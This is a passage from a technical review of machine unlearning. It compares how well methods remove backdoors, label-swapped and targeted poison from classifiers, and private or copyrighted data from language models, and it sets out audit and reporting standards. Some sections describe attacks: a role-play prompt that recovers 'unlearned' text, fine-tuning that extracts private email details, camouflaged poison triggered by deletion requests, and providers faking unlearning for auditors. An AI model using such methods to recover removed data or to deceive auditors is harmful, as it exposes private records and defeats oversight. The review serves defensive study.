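In a test with a patch backdoor and half the poison identified, the original neurons at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned pictures. After five epochs, this fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

Schoepf and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images corrupted with random labels, swapped classes or a patch. The scores below are averages over those three corruptions and ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%.

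| | Corrupted pictures given their true label (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 |
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 |
| NPO | 64.84 | 87.59 |
| GA | 63.98 | 86.97 |
| Retraining without the identified pictures | 53.61 | 90.46 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 |
| SCRUB | 47.09 | 90.71 |

Nine of the ten discovery rates leave some corrupted pictures in the retain set, which is why retraining scores so badly here. The averages therefore don't show how the methods would rank if every corrupted picture were identified. The averages also come from a network with half the usual capacity. At full capacity, REM's share of corrected pictures fell to 65.35%.

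A simpler version of REM may be enough under full identification. Schoepf and colleagues tested a variant that kept NPO but trained on only the retain set instead of the full dataset. It corrected 77.31% of the corrupted pictures on average, compared with 81.16% for the complete method. When all the poison is known, the retain set is clean and there is no undiscovered poison to redirect into spare neurons, so most of the benefit would come from suppressing the poison and then repairing the network on clean data.

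GA's average loss of about three points is also much milder than the collapse that Pawelczyk and colleagues observed. Schoepf and colleagues stopped GA, like NPO, when accuracy on the known poison reached 20%, which limits how much it can change the model.

### Targeted poison

The most direct conflict with Pawelczyk and colleagues concerns gradient matching, the attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen picture. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this attack on a ResNet-18 with 500 altered CIFAR-10 pictures. GD on the remaining data removed the attack about as well as retraining did and kept test accuracy high. SCRUB and SSD also removed it but lost considerable accuracy, while Bad Teacher failed. Pawelczyk and colleagues had found that GD helped little or not at all and that SCRUB failed completely.

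Li and colleagues started from the misclassified test picture rather than a list of the poison, and estimated how strongly each training picture influenced the error. They then changed the test picture and its label, and flagged training pictures whose estimated influence consistently fell. On CIFAR-10, this found only 19.4% of the poison, or about 97 pictures. Just 3.3% of the flagged pictures were poisoned, so the forget set must also have contained roughly 2,800 clean pictures.

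Retraining without the flagged pictures reduced the attack's success from 100% to zero, while retraining without the other 403 or so poisoned pictures left it at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that the few poisoned pictures they found account for nearly all of the attack. But the first retraining, unlike the second, also left out the 2,800 clean pictures that the detector had flagged. These were flagged because they seemed to affect the classification of the target, so removing them could also have corrected the error. Removing only the 97 flagged poisoned pictures would have separated the two effects.

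The attacks also have few targets. Each affects a single test picture, and the published success rates are averages over three random seeds, so a rate of zero may represent only three correct answers. As in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, some of the attacks may have succeeded only narrowly.

The result is still evidence against the claim that further clean training can never undo targeted poisoning. GD succeeded here even though about four-fifths of the poison remained in its training data. The result is much weaker evidence that GD removes the poison's influence, because a network can classify the target correctly and still differ from a retrained one.

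### Why the results differ

Pawelczyk and colleagues say their attacks are more adversarial than those in earlier work. Gradient matching and gradient canceling are more elaborate than a white patch, since the attacker optimises every poisoned picture against a network. But Li and colleagues also used gradient matching, so the type of attack can't explain the disagreement between the two groups. More elaborate attacks also aren't always harder to repair. GD recovered most of the accuracy lost to gradient canceling, whereas a simple patch still worked after 100 epochs of clean training in the experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues.

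A second explanation is the computing limit. Goel and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 4,000 steps and allowed GD another 1,000, or 25% of the original training. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed 10%. The difference almost disappears when measured in epochs, however. Each of Goel and colleagues' steps used 512 pictures, so 1,000 steps cover the CIFAR-10 training set about ten times, and Pawelczyk and colleagues also allowed ten epochs. The percentages differ because one network originally trained for about 41 epochs and the other for 100. (If the second figure was really 40, as one passage in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study states, the two limits were practically the same.)

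The limit also doesn't explain the successes against backdoors. In a *MUBox* test with 1,000 forgotten pictures, SCRUB took about 3% as long as retraining and SSD took less than 1%. Both methods also removed the patch backdoor in *MUBox*, but they may have taken longer there because the forget set was larger.

The size of the steps could matter more than their number. Goel and colleagues kept the original training settings for GD, with a step size of 0.025, while Pawelczyk and colleagues report a step size of 0.001. Over the same ten epochs, steps 25 times as large can move the weights much further from the poisoned model. Li and colleagues used Goel and colleagues' code and training procedure, so their GD probably also took the larger steps. This could explain why their GD reversed a targeted attack and Pawelczyk and colleagues' GD did not, but the forget sets and the choice of targets also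 differed.

SSD's results also depend heavily on its settings. Goel and colleagues found that only a few of the settings that best preserved accuracy removed the backdoor. It is unclear which settings Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so poor tuning may partly explain why SSD failed in their experiments.

### Choosing settings without the trigger or the target

Tuning can use up the computing time that unlearning was supposed to save. Goel and colleagues tried eight settings for SCRUB in each experiment. A run took about 17 minutes on average, so eight runs would take 135 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining. They tried 50 settings for SSD, but those take much less time because SSD computes its importance values only once. In Schoepf and colleagues' tests of SSD on CIFAR-10, this took about four seconds, and each further setting took about 0.2 seconds.

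The owner also needs a way to recognise a good result. Goel and colleagues' rule, which gives equal weight to changed predictions on the known poison and accuracy on held-out data, has a flaw even for backdoors. About a tenth of the patched pictures already belonged to class zero, so a setting scores higher for getting them wrong. A setting that changes the predictions on this tenth can lose up to ten points of ordinary accuracy without scoring lower overall. SSD's average loss on CIFAR-10 was 8.94 points, and Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this flaw caused some of its worst results.

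Potion's search avoids the problem by stopping at 20% instead of aiming for zero. A threshold below about 10% would damage the network, which could reach it only by misclassifying pictures whose labels are correct, and with a threshold above about 50% the search would stop before the backdoor is gone. The safe range is fairly wide, but the owner has to guess how many of the poisoned pictures already belonged to the attacker's class.

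Like Goel and colleagues' rule, Potion's search is unsuitable for targeted or Gaussian poison, where every label is correct, because it would keep changing the network until the network misclassified most of the altered pictures. An owner who knows the target can check whether the network now classifies it correctly, but this is a poor test because an unrelated change to the network can also correct the classification of a single picture. Indiscriminate poison is the easiest case, since accuracy on clean held-out pictures directly measures the damage.

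Using a method's published settings avoids the search but can be risky. *MUBox* used published settings for every method, and SSD removed the patch backdoor with little loss of accuracy. But when SSD was used to forget 1,000 clean pictures chosen at random from all classes, test accuracy fell from 93.24% to 50.14%.

### Results by type of poison

The table covers image classifiers. Except in the case marked "partly identified", the owner had every poisoned picture.

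| Poison | Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch, 100 to 1,000 pictures | SSD with Goel and colleagues' tuning | 86% of retrained accuracy on patched pictures | 4.1 points of accuracy |
| White patch, 100 to 1,000 pictures | Potion | 94.5% of retrained accuracy on patched pictures | 1.2 points; about 8% of retraining time |
| Larger patch, 5,000 pictures | SCRUB, SSD and others in *MUBox* | Trigger rarely works | Little accuracy |
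| Half the labels swapped in two classes | SSD | No improvement | 1.6 points on CIFAR-10; 5.4 on CIFAR-100 |
| 2,500 or 5,000 labels swapped across ten classes | SCRUB, SalUn | Accuracy restored, false labels mostly gone | Little accuracy |
| Targeted | GD, Pawelczyk and colleagues | Minimal or no improvement | Little accuracy |
| Targeted, partly identified | GD, Li and colleagues | About as good as retraining, on very few targets | Little accuracy |
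| Indiscriminate | GD | 80% to 87% of lost accuracy recovered | 10% of training computation |
| Gaussian, 750 pictures | NGD | About 72% of the detectable trace removed | 2.6 points of accuracy |

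## When can a claim of successful unlearning be trusted?

Most model owners who use unlearning want to remove something other than poison, such as private records, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. If a method fails to remove known poison, nobody can claim that it reproduces retraining in general. But that failure doesn't show how well the method would work on other data, and success on poison shows even less about that.

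### What one test can prove

Failing a poison test is more informative than passing one, because the bound that defines certified unlearning must hold for every possible forget set and every set S of resulting models. A poison test covers only one forget set and one S, such as the models that obey a certain trigger.

Suppose retraining produces a model that obeys the trigger in 1% of runs, and unlearning produces one in 60%. With δ = 0, the definition requires

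0.60 ≤ e^ε × 0.01,

so ε must be at least ln 60, or about 4.1. This one test rules out every stronger guarantee. If unlearning had also produced such a model in 1% of runs, the test would have ruled out nothing, because the two procedures could still differ in other behaviour or on other forget sets.

A failure also shows only that a method does not work with the settings tested. GD failed to remove targeted poison at the small step size Pawelczyk and colleagues used, but it removed the same kind of poison in the *Delta-Influence* experiments, which probably used larger steps.

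### Is poison a special case?

Poison may be unusually hard to remove because the attacker designs it to have a large effect. By contrast, retraining a classifier without a few hundred random clean pictures barely changes it, so even an unlearning method that does nothing will produce a model close to the retrained one. A private phone number is more like an isolated fact than a general rule, so there may be little else to remove once the model can no longer produce the number.

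But ordinary data can have indirect effects too. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model gained from the forget set and can apply beyond those examples. A backdoor is one case. In their other case, which involves no attacker, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics in general. If the developer later has to delete the solutions, they could pass a test that covers only the forget set by making the model fail on those problems. A model retrained without the solutions would also do worse on new problems, so a properly unlearned model should as well.

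The poison results are therefore most relevant to unlearning data that taught a model something general. They are weaker evidence about unlearning a few ordinary records, since a model retrained without them may hardly differ from the original.

### Removing examples and removing abilities

Removing dangerous knowledge is a different problem, because the developer usually wants to remove an ability rather than a list of examples. Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" is the wrong name for this. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a model that must not help with bomb-making may still explain the relevant chemistry, because the training data can't determine that.

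Retraining may also be the wrong standard when the goal is to block dangerous answers, because a retrained model can learn the same dangerous facts from textbooks that stay in the retain set. A method that reproduced the retrained model would delete the chosen examples perfectly but fail to make the model safe. Conversely, a model that refuses all dangerous questions may be safe enough for its purpose even though the forgotten examples still influence it. A method's failure on poison is therefore only indirect evidence about whether it can block dangerous answers.

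Yoon and colleagues accept that it is often enough for a model to stop giving the answers it was meant to forget. They would even accept "unlearning" as a broad term if researchers said which kind they meant and tested for it. But they object that researchers often promise deletion and test only whether the model still gives those answers. The practice is uneven across four common benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Comparison with a retrained model |
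|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Yes, but several later studies leave it out |
| MUSE | News articles and Harry Potter material | For privacy leakage, but not for memorised text or facts |
| RWKU | Facts about well-known people | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security | No |

Leftover influence still matters to a developer who only wants to block answers, because others may be able to modify the model. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision, restored material that the model seemed to have forgotten.

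### Private data in language models

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal details from the Enron emails, a public collection of about 500,000 messages. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the emails and some news articles, and then applied 19 unlearning methods. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the news alone.

They tried to extract the details by asking directly, by putting example questions and answers in the prompt, and by fine-tuning the unlearned model on 50 examples. The table gives the percentage of details recovered when the developer knew 20% of the private data. For the unlearned models, the percentage covers only the details in that known 20%. RMU is a method that distorts the model's internal representations of the forgotten texts.

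| | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning | Epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.53 | 29.94 | 60.60 | 3 |
| GA | 0.49 | 0.49 | 54.27 | 10 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.24 | 56.83 | 3 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18.32 | 10 |
| Retrained model | 0.02 | 4.95 | 13.14 | 3 |

GA and NPO look almost perfect when tested with direct questions. But after the same three epochs of fine-tuning, the NPO model output 56.83% of the details, compared with 13.14% for the retrained model, so most of what NPO appeared to delete was still there. The retrained model may have guessed some details correctly, since company email addresses often follow a pattern.

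The comparison is less clear for GA and RMU, because their models had ten epochs of fine-tuning and the retrained model had three. With ten, the retrained model might also have revealed more. RMU also lowered its model's score for answering questions about the news from 27.35 to 8.35. When the prompt contained examples, the RMU model revealed nothing, whereas the retrained model revealed 4.95%, so RMU overshot the standard set by retraining.

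GA may have failed partly because the developer's list of private data was incomplete. When the developer knew half of the private data, recovery after fine-tuning fell to 30.82% for GA but stayed at 56.61% for NPO.

The same problem appeared with the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors. After GA, direct questions recovered none of the known facts, but fine-tuning recovered 26.19% of them. Fine-tuning the retrained model recovered 2.13% of all the private facts.

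### Information that remains inside the model

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) examines models' internal activations instead of their answers. The researchers recorded the last hidden layer's activations for each text. They then trained two simple classifiers to predict whether the text belonged to the forget set, one using the original model's activations and the other using the unlearned model's, and required their predictions to agree. How well the classifiers predict together gives an estimate, in bits, of the information about the forget set that both models hold, which the researchers call residual knowledge. If half the texts come from the forget set, the maximum is one bit.

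On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after GA, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model. Results for Gemma and Qwen models were similar. The retrained model's near-zero score suggests that the classifiers had not merely learned to tell the texts apart by subject, because they should then have worked on the retrained model too.

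The figures are less reliable than the ranking. Under the study's definitions, residual knowledge and "unlearned knowledge" should add up to the information in the original model, which does not depend on the unlearning method. For Llama, the published estimates give sums ranging from 0.63 bits for GA to 0.89 bits for RMU, so some of the estimates must be substantially wrong.

Residual knowledge also correlated with how often attackers could reverse the unlearning. For fine-tuning attacks on Llama, the correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a standard membership test. This suggests the measure detects something an attacker can use, though it doesn't show how much of any particular text the attacker would recover.

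### Copyrighted text

The evidence on copyrighted text is thinner. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined a published Llama-2 model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. They scored answers to 35 questions by overlap with the correct answers. The original model scored 0.973 and the unlearned one 0.568, but telling the unlearned model to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" raised its score to 0.779.

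Some of the knowledge had evidently survived, but how much of it came from the books is unknown. A model retrained without the novels could have learned the same facts from reviews and fan sites, and there was no such model for comparison. The researchers also kept only questions on which the original and unlearned models had differed, so the sample is unrepresentative.

The results on RWKU are harder to interpret. After NPO had supposedly removed facts about ten people, a Llama-3 model scored 0.868 on ordinary questions about them, up from 0.794 before unlearning. Since there was no loss on ordinary questions, a high score under a special prompt isn't evidence that hidden knowledge has returned.

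These three audits found leftover influence from data that nobody had designed to be hard to remove, so approximate methods also fail on data other than poison. None of the audits tested the unlearning of dangerous knowledge, such as the knowledge WMDP measures.

### Retraining from a saved state

An owner can avoid these doubts with exact unlearning. In a design that Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, the owner divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' predictions. To delete an example, the owner retrains only the models that used it. If the owner also saves checkpoints of each model during training and records the order of its data, retraining can start from the last checkpoint before the example appeared.

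The amount of retraining saved depends on where the deleted examples are. If the data is split into 20 equal parts, one example affects one part, but ten examples scattered at random affect about eight on average. With 750 scattered examples, all 20 parts will almost certainly be affected, so the owner has to retrain everything. This design is better suited to poison from a single source, such as one website, if the owner has kept that source's data together. Even if nothing is ever deleted, each model may be less accurate because it learns from only a twentieth of the data.

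Checkpoints are most useful when the poison entered training late. If it first appeared in the last tenth of a language model's training, repeating that tenth from the earlier checkpoint without the poison removes its influence completely. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network used every picture in the first epoch, so almost no checkpoint would have been free of poison.

### Certified methods and their costs

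Certified methods start from a model that has already used the forgotten data and mask the remaining difference with noise. The oldest practical ones apply to linear models. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, describe one from Guo and colleagues. It uses the loss's first and second derivatives to estimate how far the best weights would move without the deleted example, and moves them there in one step. It also keeps a running upper bound on the error of these estimates. When the bound exceeds

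σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)),

where σ is the size of the noise added during training, the owner must retrain from scratch. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this threshold is about 0.2σ.

Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit the threshold by submitting slightly altered training data designed to make the error bound jump when the owner deletes it. The guarantee still holds, but the owner has to retrain far more often, and full retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as the quick update.

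Deep networks need other methods. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, most certified methods for them use noisy fine-tuning. An alternative is *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), which works as follows:

1. Train for T steps of gradient descent, using the whole dataset at each step, and save the weights from K steps before the end.
2. Add random noise to the final weights before using the model.
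3. When a deletion request arrives, return to the saved weights, train for K steps on the retain set and add noise again.

If K is a tenth of T, unlearning takes about a tenth of the original computation. An owner who saved no checkpoint can reconstruct one by solving an equation that reverses each training step.

The saved weights still carry some influence from the forget set, so the noise has to be large enough to mask the largest possible difference between the two models. That difference depends on the smoothness constant L, which limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. At each step, the gap between two training runs can grow by a factor of up to 1 + ηL, where η is the learning rate. If ηL is 0.1, a hundred steps could multiply the gap by nearly 14,000. Koloskova and colleagues point out that the required noise therefore grows exponentially with L, which is hard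 to calculate for modern networks. The proof also assumes that every step uses the full dataset, but owners normally train large networks in batches.

Model clipping, one of two methods that Koloskova and colleagues propose, does not need L. Each step trains on the retain set, shrinks the whole list of weights if its length exceeds a limit C, and adds noise:

θ ← clip(θ − η(g + λθ)) + ξ.

Here g is the gradient on the retain set, λ is the strength of weight decay, and each component of ξ has standard deviation σ. After clipping, any two models are at most 2C apart. The noise then makes them harder to tell apart, and each step multiplies δ by a constant factor. With σ = C and ε = 1, the published formula gives a factor of about 0.51, so 18 steps bring δ below 0.00001.

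This guarantee requires a lot of noise. A noise vector with d components has a length of about σ√d. For the 20,000-weight network in Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, σ = C would make the noise about 141 times as long as the clipped weights. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, the ratio would be about 3,300. More steps or a weaker guarantee would allow less noise, but Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that large models are a problem for this approach.

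They then repair the model by ordinary training on the retain set. In the small CIFAR-10 network, their two methods reached 50% accuracy in 23 and 24 epochs, 20% to 23% fewer than the 30 needed for retraining. They also applied one method to the last layers of a ResNet-18 whose other layers had been trained on public data, and it reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. These reductions are far below the 90% that Pawelczyk and colleagues required.

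### Do the guarantees hold up in tests?

Sarmasarkar and colleagues compared certified and uncertified methods in July 2026. Their auditor trains a model on the retain set plus a random half of some candidate examples, then runs the unlearning method to remove that half. A separate program, given the unlearned model but not the choice, guesses which candidates were in the half. If unlearning worked, its guesses should be no better than chance. The auditor repeats this many times and converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence.

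The table gives the bounds for uncertified methods. On CIFAR-100, the researchers chose the candidates at random or mostly from classes other than those in the retain set. The text experiment used lines spoken by Shakespeare's characters. The last method relies on second derivatives, and its guarantee applies only to convex losses.

| | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
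|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| GA, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Second-derivative method | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

For model clipping, the bound was close to zero at every setting, and for rewind-to-delete it was small.

A bound of 80 combines evidence from 3,000 guesses, so although e^80 is about 10^34, the bound doesn't mean that an attacker could identify any one training picture with near certainty. By a rough calculation from the audit's formula, it means that about two-thirds of the guesses were right, which is still a clear failure to match retraining.

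The bounds of 80 and zero aren't directly comparable, because the auditor tested certified methods with six groups of 750 pictures instead of 4,500 single ones. Only large groups gave it a realistic chance of beating random guessing. But there are only 20 ways to choose half of six groups, so even if the auditor had guessed perfectly in all 100 runs, the formula would have given a bound of only about 3.2. The auditor's accuracy is a better basis for comparison. It was well above chance against most uncertified methods and close to chance against model clipping.

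A low bound from an audit also doesn't confirm a guarantee. Model clipping scored about zero even when its guaranteed ε was 100,000, which is too weak to be meaningful. The noise may hide more than the proof establishes, or the auditor may be too weak to find what remains. For the same reason, GA's score of 0.17 on Shakespeare shows only that this test failed to find a trace. Other tests might find one, and GA has no proof that rules this out.

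The second-derivative method comes with a proof that assumes a convex loss. The network's loss was not convex, so the proof did not apply, and the method produced the highest bound in the table. An owner who relies on a certificate needs to check that the trained network meets its assumptions.

### When perfect deletion triggers an attack

Even exact retraining can make a model worse if the remaining data is poisoned. Di, Douglas and colleagues, in *Hidden Poison* (2023), designed an attack that takes advantage of this:

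1. The attacker adds two groups of altered pictures to the training data. One group contains targeted poison, and the other, the camouflage, cancels its effect.
2. The owner trains a model on everything. It classifies the target correctly, so nothing seems wrong.
3. The attacker asks the owner to delete the camouflage.
4. The owner retrains without it. The poison now takes effect, and the new model misclassifies the target.

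The attacker makes both the poison and the camouflage by gradient matching. If the poison consists of altered bird pictures meant to make the network call a truck a bird, the camouflage consists of altered truck pictures whose gradients push the network back towards the right label. Both sets keep their correct labels, so the camouflage looks no more suspicious than the poison.

On CIFAR-10, the camouflage hid a working poison at least 70% of the time in four network designs, including ResNet-18, and about 30% of the time in two others. Most of these figures come from ten or fewer trials, so they are rough. An attacker can test the attack privately and use only a version that works. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

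The owner in this case has done what the deletion request asked, and a certificate for the deletion would be valid. Di and colleagues argue that any method that closely imitates retraining should also set off the attack, and they confirmed this for one approximate method. A method that leaves much of the camouflage's influence in place might accidentally protect the owner from the attack.

This is consistent with the case for retraining under full identification, because here the forget set contains none of the poison. Proving that certain examples are gone does not establish the quality of the remaining examples, so an owner should test a model again after honouring a deletion request, as after any other change to the training data.

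### What a credible report should contain

Yoon and colleagues recommend that a report on unlearning name its reference model and explain where it came from. Ideally, the reference is a model retrained on the retain set with the same settings. If that takes too much compute, the developer can use a checkpoint from before training on the forgotten data, or repeat the experiment on a smaller model, and should explain what the substitute can't show.

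The developer should then run every test on the original and retrained models as well as the unlearned one. A test is useful only if it detects the data in the original model and not in the retrained one. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) describes a membership test that failed this check. The test was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random forgotten text above a random text from outside the training set. A retrained model should score about 0.5, but this one scored 0.257, so the test would have rejected even perfect unlearning. When the researchers replaced the outside texts with unused ones from the same source as the forgotten texts, the score rose to 0.523. The original outside texts had probably differed from the forgotten ones in some way unrelated to membership.

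A test can also fail to detect training data even before unlearning. In *PrivUn*, a common membership test scored 0.436 on the model trained on the private emails and 0.424 after unlearning. A developer who reported only the second score could have presented it as evidence of success.

Beyond these checks, a report should cover the following points:

- What the forgotten data could have done. For poison, this means testing the trigger or the target. For private records, it means trying to extract them, including by fine-tuning, with equal effort on the retrained model. For data that taught a skill, it means setting new problems that require the skill.
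- Accuracy on other tasks, compared with the retrained model's.
- How the developer chose the forget set and what share of the unwanted data it contains.
- The total computation, including every setting the developer tried, and the rule for choosing among them.
- Results for several training runs and forget sets, including those on which the method failed.
- For a certified method, the values of ε and δ, the reference procedure, and evidence that the trained model meets each assumption of the proof.

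*Deletion You Can Check* points out that the developer needs a retrained model only to validate the audit, not for each later deletion request. The validation should still use the same kind of data and model as those requests, because a test that works in one setting may fail in another.

An outsider also has to consider whether the developer is honest. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents attacks in which a provider makes a model's outputs look as if it has unlearned data when it hasn't. Certificates don't solve this problem by themselves because they describe a procedure, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that guarantees based on random training provide no evidence that someone could inspect about a particular record. An outside auditor therefore needs access to the model's weights and to records of how the developer trained and changed the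 model.
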